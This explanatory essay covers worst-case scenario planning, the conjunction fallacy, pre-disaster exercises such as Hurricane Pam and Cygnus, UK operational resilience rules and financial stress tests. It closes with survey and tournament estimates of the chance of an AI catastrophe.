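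The public has often mistaken these scenarios for forecasts. In July 2009 the government published a reasonable worst case of 65,000 British deaths from swine flu. The pandemic killed 457 people in the UK, and the planners looked foolish. Comparing the two numbers alone is unfair, because a worst case should be worse than what usually happens. But the government had given people no good way to tell whether the chance of 65,000 deaths was 1 in 5 or 1 in 500.

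The opposite mistake did more harm. The 2017 register described an influenza pandemic that could kill up to 750,000 people and, separately, a new infectious disease that could kill up to 100. Covid-19 was a new infectious disease, and it killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. Someone had judged a much larger outbreak of a new disease too unlikely to count as a reasonable worst case, and planners who relied on the register had little reason to question that judgment.

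One problem is that a "reasonable" worst case can mean something different for each risk. If officials discard flood scenarios rarer than 1 in 100 and influenza scenarios rarer than 1 in 10,000, influenza will look worse on the register even if the two are equally dangerous. Using the same probability for every worst case would solve this, but for attacks it would require estimates that nobody can make well.

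In the early 2010s, the registers gave accidents and natural disasters numerical bands of likelihood but rated terrorist attacks only by "relative plausibility". The 2023 edition put attacks on the same scale as other risks, with five bands from less than 0.2% to more than 25%. The likelihoods covered five years for most risks but two for malicious ones, because officials can't predict an enemy's actions as far ahead. The edition also described variations on many of its scenarios. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which had reviewed the method for the government, had recommended using more than one scenario for a risk.

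In July 2024 the official inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It told the government to stop relying on a single reasonable worst case for each kind of risk and to assess a wider range of scenarios. It also objected that planners had focused on coping with the worst case and had thought too little about how to prevent it. The risk register published in January 2025 still used the term "reasonable worst case".

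The inquiry's advice is sensible, but officials with a wider range of scenarios still have to judge how likely each one is. If they have five scenarios for a new disease, they must decide which ones to provide hospital beds for. The advantage of the wider range is that they would have to explain why they chose the mild one.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier

People who read a scenario without a probability will probably supply their own, and they do so unreliably. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments on what they called the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things together are more likely than one of them alone.

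In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

Another experiment is closer to disaster planning. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations.

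| What the forecasters judged | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Suspension of relations | 0.14% |
| Invasion of Poland and suspension of relations | 0.47% |

The second event is a special case of the first, yet its estimate was more than three times as high. The averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few extreme answers. Students made a similar mistake about a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people, putting the chance at 2.2% for a flood anywhere in North America and 3.1% for one that followed an earthquake in California.

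Researchers have repeated the Linda experiment many times, and the size of the effect depends a good deal on how they ask. Klaus Fiedler reported in 1988 that the error rate fell from 91% to 22% when people had to say how many of 100 women like Linda would fit each description. In 2010 Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin found an error rate of 58% among people who answered alone and 33% when a correct answer earned them money. People who could discuss the question did better still. Some critics think many people who get it wrong read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist".

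That explanation doesn't apply to the forecasters, because neither group saw the other's question. Those who read only about the suspension of relations probably failed to think of a reason for it, while the second group's question gave them one. Experiments on terrorism are consistent with this. In 1993 Eric Johnson and three colleagues found that people would pay about $14 for flight insurance that covered only terrorism, and about $12 for insurance that covered death from any cause. In 2005 David Mandel found that people thought a terrorist attack was more likely when he split it into types than when he asked about an attack in general.

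A prescribed scenario has to be detailed enough for an insurer to calculate its losses. The US Treasury's scenario of an attack on Ashburn includes a cargo jet, eleven data centres and a week-long cloud outage. Each detail makes this exact event less likely, but may well make it seem more likely to whoever reads the form.

Specialists can make the opposite mistake if they split an attack into as many steps as Battelle's bioterrorism model did, because each path then looks negligible. The Swiss draft addresses both mistakes well by treating a scenario as representative of a whole class of events and calling for the probability of the class. For Ashburn, that would mean estimating how often any terrorist attack costs insurers about $15 billion or more. Someone still has to decide how wide the class is, and the probability would be very different for "any attack on a data centre".

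### A rough range or no number at all?

The usual objection to estimating the probability of an attack is false precision. A committee may choose 0.5% because it is a round figure, and others may later use it as if it had been measured. The £200 million example shows how much damage this can do when a capital requirement depends on the number. Lloyd's at least avoids this problem by not stating how likely its scenarios are.

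There is some evidence that people discard useful information when they refuse to be precise. Jeffrey Friedman and four colleagues studied nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and reported in 2018 that rounding them to a few broad categories made them less accurate. But most of those questions were about events in the following months, so the forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Nobody gets such practice with attacks that come once in 200 or 500 years, and the study can't show that an expert can tell 0.2% from 0.6%.

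Giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure or none. The attack in the table of three questions had a 0.07% to 1.04% chance of happening each year, or about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 100. Rebonato (2019) still aimed only for an "approximate but robust estimate" in *A financially justifiable and practically implementable approach to coherent stress testing*.

The range's usefulness depends on the decision. It is enough to settle whether to buy a protective measure that breaks even at 0.03% or 2%, because both figures are outside the range.

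The capital requirement under the 1-in-200 standard changes at a probability of 0.5%. The range includes 0.5%, so the calculation cannot settle which requirement applies. A regulator that wants insurers to be able to survive the attack will have to require it explicitly.

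## 2001 to 2025: exercises held before the disaster came

A regulator can require an insurer to hold enough money to survive a specified attack, but that requirement doesn't test whether people would make sensible decisions during the attack. Governments use exercises to test that, and several times since 2001 a disaster has struck soon after officials rehearsed something like it. Each case can be examined for whether the scenario resembled the event, whether the exercise exposed the weakness that mattered, and whether anyone fixed that weakness in time.

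### Hijacked airliners and anthrax letters

In the two years before September 11, 2001, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which guards American and Canadian airspace, ran drills that simulated hijackers using airliners as weapons. One imagined target was the World Trade Center, according to a 2004 USA Today story that Representative Jan Schakowsky's office reproduced. Another proposed drill involved a plane heading for the Pentagon, but defence officials called it unrealistic and NORAD never ran it.

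The drills resembled the attacks less than it may seem. NORAD said no drill had matched the attacks exactly, since the hijacked flights in its drills took off from abroad, as The Week's *Eerie drills* reported. The real hijackers took over domestic flights. In Associated Press' *NORAD Trained for Hijacking Event Before Terrorist Attacks* (2001), NORAD's commander described a drill involving a flight from abroad, which gave fighter pilots more time than they had on September 11. NORAD officers first heard of a problem that day at 8:38 a.m., about eight minutes before the first plane hit. Only seven sites had fighters on alert, none in the immediate New York or Washington areas, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute*.

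The procedures were also too slow. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17* describes how a request for fighters had to go from the aviation authority's headquarters to the Pentagon, up to the defence secretary's office for approval, and back down through NORAD. The fighters were then supposed to follow the hijacked plane discreetly from five miles behind. The protocols did not provide for intercepting it. A drill with a plane coming in from overseas would have strained this system much less. *9-11*, a blog analysis of the military's exercises, argues that the hijackings in them generally took place only on paper and did not prepare NORAD or the government for the attacks.

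Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise, took place near Washington in June 2001. Former Senator Sam Nunn played the president. In the scenario, terrorists infected about 3,000 people in three states, and the players had roughly 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country. Within two simulated weeks, 16,000 people had smallpox. The organisers assumed each patient would infect ten others, which some epidemiologists thought was too many.

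That autumn somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so most of what the players had argued about, such as quarantine and scarce vaccine, hardly applied. Health officials didn't realise that spores could leak out of a sealed envelope in a sorting machine, which a smallpox exercise was unlikely to reveal. As a result, they were slow to give antibiotics to postal workers in Washington, two of whom died.

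Dark Winter may still have done some good. In November 2001 the government ordered 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine. But it had already ordered 40 million in 2000, and the anthrax letters had since caused widespread fear, so it is hard to tell how much the exercise contributed.

### Hurricane Pam

The closest match between a scenario and a disaster is Hurricane Pam, a July 2004 exercise in which a fictional storm flooded New Orleans, thirteen months before Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. It is one of the main cases in *Stress Testing Governance* (2022), where the law professor Rory Van Loo counts exercises as a kind of stress test and asks why they so often fail to improve readiness.

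Louisiana requested the exercise in the late 1990s. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) agreed, then put it off for more than five years and cut several of the planned scenarios. About 300 officials took part and had to decide what to do about swamped hospitals and hundreds of thousands of people trapped by floodwater.

The problems in Katrina were largely the ones officials had rehearsed, but some of Pam's details were wrong. Its planners assumed that water would flow over the levees, whereas in Katrina many of the levees and floodwalls broke. They also projected more than 60,000 deaths, partly because they assumed that only about a third of residents would leave. Most people left before Katrina, which killed fewer than 2,000.

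FEMA nevertheless had no detailed plan when Katrina struck. It was slow to send rescuers and supplies, it turned away truckloads of donated water, and firefighters who had come to help spent days in hotels waiting for orders. Louisiana officials did use parts of the unfinished Pam plan, including some search and rescue arrangements. Van Loo blames much of the failure on the delay, because the final report came too late for big changes. He also points out that many of the most senior decision-makers had not attended the exercise.

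### Alice, Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

Britain held two relevant exercises in 2016. The first, Alice, was about an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed South Korea's outbreak of the year before, in which officials had quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced twelve actions, including a plan for expanding diagnostic testing and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation.

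Heather Hallett (2024), who chairs the UK Covid-19 inquiry, found in its first report, *Module 1 report*, that the health department never assigned the twelve actions to anyone. The department completed some of them only partly and never wrote the briefing on South Korea.

The second exercise, Cygnus, brought together more than 950 people in October 2016. Its scenario was an influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths, which was roughly the scale of Covid-19. The organisers concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. Nobody mentioned that conclusion when a National Security Council committee met to discuss pandemic flu four months later.

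The committee asked for a board to carry out improvements, but the board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials were busy preparing for a possible exit from the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete. One finished task was a draft law on pandemic influenza. The UK government (2026) says in its new pandemic strategy that this draft gave it a head start on the Coronavirus Act 2020, although ministers needed powers that the draft did not include.

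The inquiry's finding about the wrong pandemic applies to Cygnus but doesn't fully explain the neglect, because the department also neglected the lessons of Alice, which was about a coronavirus. Officials had been hearing similar lessons for years. A 2003 exercise about SARS, another coronavirus disease, had drawn attention to contact tracing, protective equipment and care homes.

The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, took place in August 2019. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a new influenza virus that tourists pick up in China and carry around the world. Forecasters in the scenario expected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. Twelve states, 87 hospitals and 19 federal departments and agencies took part.

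HHS learned that it was supposed to lead the response but lacked the authority to assign tasks to other departments and enough money to pay them. It would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies. The country could not make enough masks, needles or syringes, and in a pandemic it could not import enough either. States did not know how to ask for federal help. Most of this proved accurate in 2020, but HHS had little chance to act on it. The report is dated January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of Covid-19, and the five months after the exercise were too short to build a mask industry.

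Cygnus and Crimson Contagion shared a more basic flaw. Cygnus began in the seventh week of its pandemic and Crimson Contagion 47 days after the first American case, so players in both skipped the first weeks, when testing and contact tracing have the best chance of containing an outbreak. Hallett found that no British exercise had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. Van Loo makes the same complaint about testing in Crimson Contagion, and thinks officials could have prepared a faster way to approve laboratories at little expense.

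South Korea did much better. It had built a network of public and private laboratories after its 2015 MERS outbreak. In December 2019, according to Reuters, its disease experts also held a small exercise about a family who return from China with an unknown pneumonia, and worked out how they would identify the virus. The MERS outbreak was probably a much bigger reason than the exercise for the country to spend money on laboratories.

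The table sums up the answers for the American and British exercises.

| Exercise | Did it resemble the event? | Did it expose the weakness that mattered? | Did anyone fix it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD drills | Partly | Apparently not | No |
| Dark Winter | Only loosely | Mostly not | No |
| Hurricane Pam | Closely | Largely | Only in part |
| Alice | Similar virus, far fewer cases | Yes, on testing and isolation | No |
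| Cygnus | Different virus, similar scale | Yes on hospitals and care, no on testing | Mostly not |
| Crimson Contagion | Different virus, similar scale | Yes on supplies and money, no on testing | No |

### Why lessons go unused

Van Loo starts from the observation that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, so they neglect disasters they have never lived through. Near misses can make this worse. NASA's engineers repeatedly saw foam break off the space shuttle's fuel tank without causing a crash, and came to see it as less dangerous. In 2003 foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, and all seven astronauts died. An exercise is supposed to give people a vivid memory of a disaster they have not lived through.

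Van Loo thinks government exercises often fail at this for four reasons, and proposes a remedy for each. Agencies can postpone exercises or send junior staff, so he wants Congress to make the important ones compulsory and regular. Agencies also keep the results to themselves, so he wants them to publish by default, and wants outsiders, such as Congress's Government Accountability Office, to help design the exercises and check what happens afterwards. To make scenarios less like the last crisis, he suggests that agencies employ senior forecasters, as the carmaker Ford does.

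The fourth problem is that exercises seldom measure how well the players did. In both Pam and Crimson Contagion, the script fixed the number of victims, so better decisions could not save anyone. Van Loo would prefer exercises that show the consequences of failure. For example, if infections double every three days, a team that acts nine days sooner will face about an eighth as many infections when it acts. Organisers could report that difference to the players. A score based on it would depend on the model, and a team could do well by guessing what the modellers had assumed.

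Compulsory exercises would have helped with Pam, which took place years late, but would have done little for Cygnus, because Britain held that exercise voluntarily and then neglected the results. Hallett concluded that British exercises and their reports had become "an end in themselves". She also found that officials and ministers changed jobs so often that departments forgot past exercises, according to Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK government's poor pandemic response*.

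The 9/11 Commission said the attacks revealed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, but imagination wasn't always missing. NORAD's planners had imagined an airliner flying into the World Trade Center, yet they still had no quick way to get fighters to a hijacked domestic flight.

Outside oversight is the most promising of Van Loo's remedies, because it deals with the third question. An auditor can keep a list of unfinished lessons and ask about them every year, whether or not a disaster comes. But people may be less honest if they know that outsiders will read the results. A National Academies paper on after-action reviews lists worries about liability and politics among the barriers to insightful ones. HHS told readers of the Crimson Contagion report to keep it in a locked container, and released it only after a freedom of information request. That much secrecy is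 hard to justify for a report about mask shortages and confusing conference calls. Van Loo, writing two years later, seems not to have known that a final version existed.

### Do exercises improve performance?

Six famous cases can't settle this, so researchers have also collected studies of exercises in general. The best evidence is about individuals. Van Loo cites a review of 26 experiments on flight simulators and a 2018 study of nursing students, who scored better on a test after practising with virtual patients whose condition suddenly worsened. A pilot can repeat the same emergency many times and learn at once whether the plane would have crashed, while a health minister may take part in only one pandemic exercise and never find out which decisions were mistakes.

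The evidence on organisations is weaker. In 2004 Edbert Hsu and colleagues published a systematic review of how hospitals train staff for disasters with many casualties. They found 21 studies, most of them about drills. The drills seemed to teach staff the procedures and reveal problems, but the studies were too weak and too different from each other to support firm conclusions. In 2017 Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed research on exercises for health emergencies. Participants commonly reported that they knew more and felt more confident, but few researchers had checked how organisations performed in a real emergency afterwards.

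Confidence is a poor substitute for that. Hospital staff may feel better prepared after a drill even if the hospital still has no spare ventilators. Many of the studies also had no comparison group, and a questionnaire on the day of the exercise can't show what people will remember three years later.

A better design would assign some hospitals to hold an exercise and others to wait, then test both groups with an unannounced drill. This would be feasible for common emergencies such as a bus crash. For a pandemic, the drill would still be a simulation. Van Loo admits that the direct evidence for expanding exercises is limited and calls his proposals working hypotheses.

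### The exercises nobody remembers

Exercises also seem more prophetic in hindsight than they were. Suppose officials hold 200 exercises about 200 independent events, each with a 2% chance of happening in the following year. On average, four of the events will happen, and the chance that at least one does is about 98%. Journalists will then find the exercises that matched and ask why nobody listened, but they are unlikely to write about the rest.

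A vague scenario makes this even easier. The US government's fifteen planning scenarios included an influenza pandemic and a major hurricane, both of which are almost certain to happen eventually. "A pandemic starts in Asia" would fit several outbreaks of the past century, far more than "a coronavirus that people spread before they have symptoms", but the more specific scenario would have been much more useful to planners deciding what to buy.

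In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners held Event 201, an exercise about a new coronavirus that kills 65 million people. They probably chose this scenario because experts who had seen SARS and MERS thought another coronavirus was worth rehearsing for. When Covid-19 appeared, some people took the exercise as proof that the organisers had known it was coming, and the center had to explain that it had not made a prediction.

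Selection can also make exercises look useless. Suppose 40 cities flood, and half of them had rehearsed a flood.

| Cities | Responded well | Responded badly |
|---|---|---|
| Had rehearsed | 12 | 8 |
| Had not rehearsed | 6 | 14 |

Cities that rehearsed responded badly 40% of the time, compared with 70% for the others. Someone who studies only the bad responses that followed an exercise will miss this difference and find eight exercises that "didn't work". Even the full table wouldn't prove that rehearsing helped, because cities that hold exercises may also have more money and better managers. Katrina and Covid-19 would both go in the top right-hand corner of the table. Inquiries are much less likely to examine a flood that a city handled well.

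The 9/11 Commission warned that once people know what happened, it is hard for them to recover the uncertainty that officials faced beforehand. The officials who rejected the Pentagon drill presumably rejected other drills that nobody has had reason to remember, so it is fairer to ask whether they had a sensible way of choosing than to fault them for that one decision. It is fairer still to judge officials on what they did with their own findings. Officials at the British health department didn't need hindsight to see that somebody should be in charge of Alice's twelve actions.

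### Pegasus

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. Its *Inquiry Recommendations* also calls on the four governments to publish a report on every civil emergency exercise unless national security prevents it. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, wanted outside experts to challenge the planning, and wanted the exercises to cover a pandemic from the first outbreak through several waves over a number of years.

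Britain held Pegasus, its largest pandemic simulation so far, in the autumn of 2025. A ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), says every government department took part, along with the devolved governments and local emergency planners. The three main days were spread over six weeks so that participants could work through different phases of the pandemic, whereas Cygnus was set entirely in the seventh week. A minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that a final phase, on recovery, would follow that summer and the full report in the winter, according to Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*.

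The UK government included some early findings in its March 2026 strategy. Participants needed a clearer idea of who makes which decisions, local planners needed better guidance, and departments had to agree on which workers should get protective equipment first when supplies are short. Cygnus had already shown that organisations planned separately from each other, and Crimson Contagion had shown that people didn't know who was responsible for what.

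In response, the government promises in the strategy, among other things, to review its list of critical workers and write a plan for sharing out protective equipment. It will also adapt its plan for respiratory pandemics to diseases that spread in other ways, such as through insects or contaminated food. The plan should then rely less on predicting which kind of pandemic will come. The health department is due to finish a draft law covering all kinds of pandemic by March 2027.

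Most of the other promises are due by 2030. After Cygnus, officials set a deadline of 2018, and they were two years past it when Covid-19 arrived. Nobody knows yet whether the next pandemic will resemble the Pegasus scenario, but Parliament can check each year how many of the promises the government has kept.

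## From 2018: limits on how long a service may fail

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform. The data transferred safely, but the platform began failing immediately, and many of the bank's 5.2 million customers had trouble using its branches, website, app and phone lines. TSB did not return to normal until December. According to the Bank of England, TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress, and regulators later fined it £48.65 million. Nobody had attacked TSB, and a test against a prescribed recession would not have found the problem.

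In July 2018, the Bank of England, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which looks after consumers and markets, proposed a different sort of test in *Building the UK financial sector's operational resilience*. They wanted boards to assume that their systems would fail, and to plan how to keep serving customers when that happened. They argued that no firm can prevent every failure, and that firms often find out what a service depends on only when something breaks. The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2018), which speaks for customers, accepted in its response that a "zero failure" regime was not achievable.

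The regulators consulted on detailed rules in December 2019, extended the comment deadline because of the pandemic, and published the final version in March 2021, according to the Bank of England, PRA and FCA's *Operational resilience* (2021). The rules took effect on 31 March 2022. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show they could meet the limits they had set for themselves.

### What a firm has to do

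A firm first lists its important business services, meaning those whose failure could threaten the firm, its policyholders if it is an insurer, or the financial system. The PRA expects the list to be fairly short and to cover services provided to outsiders, such as making payments. Payroll would not be on it, although a firm has to consider payroll if an important service depends on it.

For each service, the firm then sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption it could allow before one of those threats became real. It can find this limit by imagining the service down for a day, judging the consequences, and trying longer periods until they become unacceptable. The limit must include a length of time and hold on the busiest days, and it may also include a number or value of transactions. A service can have a second limit under the FCA's rules, which cover harm to consumers. In the PRA's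 example, a firm that looks after investors' securities decides that its customers would suffer after six hours and that its own survival would be at risk after eight.

The firm then does "mapping", which means writing down the people, processes, technology, buildings and information that each service needs, including any that belong to suppliers. Finally, it tests whether it could stay within its tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. If it couldn't, it has to fix the weakness.

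The PRA tells firms not to consider "the cause or probability of disruption" when they set a tolerance. The cause matters little to a customer who can't pay a bill. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* lists recent disruptions with different causes, including a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike and a cyberattack on ION, which supplies services for clearing derivatives. Firms can ignore probability because the tolerance depends on how long their customers and the markets could manage without the service, which is the same whether the failure is common or rare.

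This helps against attackers who adapt. If they give up on ransomware and bribe an employee instead, the firm needs a new scenario, but its tolerance doesn't change. However, a tolerance covers only a single disruption. A bank that went down for 23 hours every month would never breach a 24-hour limit, so other risk management rules would have to deal with the repeated outages.

### A bank that needs 30 hours

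Suppose a bank sets a 24-hour tolerance for outages of its payments service. It tests itself against an attack that wipes its main systems and finds that rebuilding them from clean backups would take 30 hours. The outage would exceed the tolerance by six hours, regardless of how likely such an attack is.

The bank also has a manual fallback. It normally makes 200,000 payments a day, of which 4,000 are critical, such as those for house purchases and large payments to other banks. For simplicity, assume that the critical payments fall due evenly around the clock, at about 167 an hour. A team with a separate computer can start work four hours after the attack and make 250 payments an hour. When the team starts, about 670 critical payments are waiting. It catches up 12 hours after the attack, and no critical payment is more than about four hours late. Nearly all the other payments have to wait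 for the main systems.

Whether the bank passes now depends on the terms of its tolerance. In the table, the critical payments are assumed to make up 2% of all payments by number but 70% by value.

| What the bank promises to restore within 24 hours | Result with the fallback |
|---|---|
| The full service | Fails by six hours |
| Half the usual number of payments | Fails by six hours |
| Half the usual value of payments | Passes |
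| All critical payments | Passes |

The last two promises are reasonable if the aim is to protect the financial system, but they are less reassuring to someone whose rent payment is among the other 196,000.

The recovery time also depends on having a clean copy of the records. If intruders had been altering records for two days before anyone noticed, the bank would have to restore an older copy and then work out which of about 400,000 later payments were genuine. If that took 20 hours, the whole recovery would take 50. The manual team might also be working from altered records, and so sending money to the wrong people. The PRA therefore does not count a service as within tolerance if the firm can't trust its data, and it accepts that a firm may sometimes do less harm by keeping the service suspended.

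If the scenario is severe but plausible, the bank has to find a way to meet its tolerance. It has little freedom to weigh the cost of saving six hours against the chance of an attack, because the regulators have in effect already decided that the spending is worthwhile.

### Tests of banks and payments

Under a programme called CBEST, testers attack the working systems of banks and other important firms. The Bank of England's 2023 and 2024 reviews of the results stressed basic "cyber hygiene". The 2025 review still found gaps in firms' "foundational cyber defenses", as reported in American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. Three similar reviews in a row are a good reason to assume that some attacks will succeed.

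The Bank's cyber stress tests start from that assumption. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes a scenario in which an attacker with an inside accomplice redirects payments by changing payees' details at two firms, which discover it outside business hours. Firms worked through the scenario on paper, without a pass mark. Afterwards, the Bank urged them to decide which payments were critical, check that their fallback systems had enough capacity, and prepare ways of getting clean data. It also suggested emergency cash and larger overdrafts for customers whose payments failed.

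The test also changed the standard. In 2021 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the financial system as a whole, had set its own impact tolerance, under which the system should be able to make payments by the end of the day they are due. After the test, the committee allowed for cases where rushing to meet that deadline would do more harm than missing it, or where a firm can't recover until a supplier does.

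The next test, in 2024, was about a suspected cyberattack on the settlement of wholesale transactions. According to the Bank of England, it was also voluntary. Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* says that firms considered three versions, in which the attack was suspected, confirmed or longer-lasting, and did not fully understand the committee's tolerance.

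Some of them chose to process nothing during the disruption, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025). They either wanted to avoid a mess in their records or thought that the FCA's rules on treating customers fairly stopped them from putting some customers first. The FCA replied that rigidly processing payments in the order they arrived was more likely to break those rules. It was useful to learn this before a real attack, in which the bank with the 250-an-hour fallback could have had the staff and the computer ready but made no payments because its lawyers had misread a rule.

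### A broker goes offline

Lloyd's of London runs a yearly exercise to test managing agents, the companies that manage its syndicates. According to Lloyd's (2026), the 2025 exercise simulated a cyberattack on a large insurance broker, which brings in customers and passes on their claims. In the scenario, Lloyd's cuts the broker off from the market's shared systems for almost two weeks. Meanwhile, the broker's staff text agents to ask them to approve urgent claims through personal email addresses, and rumours spread online that the agents have been hacked too.

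At the end, 84% of the agents expected that they would have stayed within their tolerances, 8% did not, and 8% didn't know. These answers are the agents' own opinions about a hypothetical outage. Their workarounds included paying policyholders directly and going back to face-to-face meetings, paper files and ink stamps. Lloyd's concluded that such methods would be hard to scale up if the outage was long or hit several brokers, and that they might lead agents to pay some claims twice. After the March 2025 deadline, about 29% of the agents still had no procedure for disconnecting a broker or didn't know whether they had one, and the figure for reconnecting a broker was 38%.

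### The insurers' fire drill

In May 2026 the PRA ran a live test of general insurers, which cover things like property and liability rather than lives. It mainly tested their finances and decisions, unlike the tests against impact tolerances. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Risk, Sustainability and Climate Risk Update, Q2 2026* (2026) says the PRA presented it as a "fire drill". Over three weeks the PRA sent insurers simulated news of a market crash, a cyberattack on manufacturers, an earthquake and tsunami in the Pacific Northwest, an Atlantic hurricane, a British windstorm and trouble collecting from reinsurers. The insurers had to keep revising their estimates and plans as the news came in.

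The results came out on 23 November. According to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026), none of the 25 participants fell below its required capital. The market crash reduced the sector's capital the most, from 183% of the requirement to 158%. Lloyd's welcomed the results in a press release, *PRA's Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test highlights the resilience* (2026).

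Much of that resilience depended on other companies. Reinsurance cut the insured losses by about 72%, so an insurer with £10 billion of claims would keep £2.8 billion. If reinsurers failed to pay a tenth of what they owed, the insurer's loss would rise by about a quarter, to about £3.5 billion. Some insurers shared their reinsurance with sister companies that might need it at the same time. Others counted on money from a parent company, and the PRA did not test whether the parents could afford it.

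The cyberattack was the hardest part to price. Hughes (2026), in *Regulator finds general insurance resilient but flags data gaps*, reported that the PRA had found weaknesses in the insurers' cyber data. The insurers relied heavily on professional judgment, and their estimates varied a good deal. Losses from the attack were fairly modest before reinsurance, but after reinsurance they were in the same range as those from the natural disasters, which suggests that reinsurance covered a much smaller share of the cyber losses.

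A three-week drill shows more about how people make decisions than a form they fill in over several months. But the PRA told insurers not to hold formal board meetings, and some used stand-in boards, so the PRA didn't always see the people who would make the biggest decisions. Seers and Tinson (2026) write in *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test* that insurers also complained about the reporting. The PRA has no plans for another such test before 2029.

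McGee (2026), in *Regulators set cyber expectations as attacks increase*, reported in November that regulators were proposing new guidance on preparing for and recovering from cyber incidents. Rees (2026), in *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, reports that the Bank is considering a test of AI's effect on finance.

### Whose limit, and for which disasters?

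Firms set their own tolerances, so the bank that needs 30 hours to recover could pass by choosing 36 hours instead of 24. It would have to justify the figure to its board and its supervisors, and according to the 2018 paper, firms and supervisors might disagree about which disruptions were manageable. A common standard, such as the Financial Policy Committee's, helps. If the attack came at noon and the bank made that day's payments 23 hours later, it would meet its own tolerance but miss the committee's. Most services have no such standard, though, and the 84% figure from Lloyd's is hard to interpret because each agent measured itself against a different limit.

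A firm also has to judge likelihood when it chooses its scenarios. The PRA does not expect firms to stay within tolerance in events "beyond severe or implausible", and says that some might be unable to if power or telecommunications failed. The 2018 paper explained that preparing for everything would cost too much. But a firm can then excuse almost any failure by calling the scenario implausible, a word that is no more precise here than in other stress tests. The Financial Policy Committee has no past data for setting the severity of its cyber scenarios, so it relies on experts such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

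The PRA partly deals with this by telling firms to test some scenarios in which they expect to fail. The bank might learn that it could cope with losing one data centre but not two. Its board then has to decide whether that is acceptable, and, as in a reverse stress test, the decision depends on how likely the scenario is.

A time limit also works only for harm that stops when the service is restored. If thieves publish customers' financial records, restoring the website doesn't make the records secret again. The 2018 paper mentioned confidentiality, but its main concern was continuity, and SecurityWeek took it to mean that in finance continuity matters more than data protection. The two aims sometimes conflict. If altered records are sending £3 million an hour to criminals, a bank that keeps its payments running for five hours meets its tolerance but may permanently lose £15 million.

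When harm is permanent, prevention matters far more than recovery, yet the PRA tells firms that these tests should not focus on prevention. A firm deciding how much to spend on preventing theft still has to ask whether the chance of a theft is above the break-even probability.

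## 2022 to 2026: estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe

A government deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe needs to know whether the chance is above the break-even probability. Plenty of estimates exist, but some are about 200 times higher than others, and many are answers to different questions.

### A tournament and two surveys

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

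The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. The institute defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. For a disaster in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% for AI experts and about 2% for superforecasters. The two groups' estimates were hardly any closer after months of argument.

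In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. When the institute asked about the next 1,000 years and included outcomes such as a large fall in human well-being, the medians were about 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon things might go wrong, and how badly.

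AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences. It received 738 responses in 2022. In 2023 it received 2,778, from about 15% of the people it contacted. The median estimate in 2023 of the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within 100 years was 5%. The average was 14.4%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

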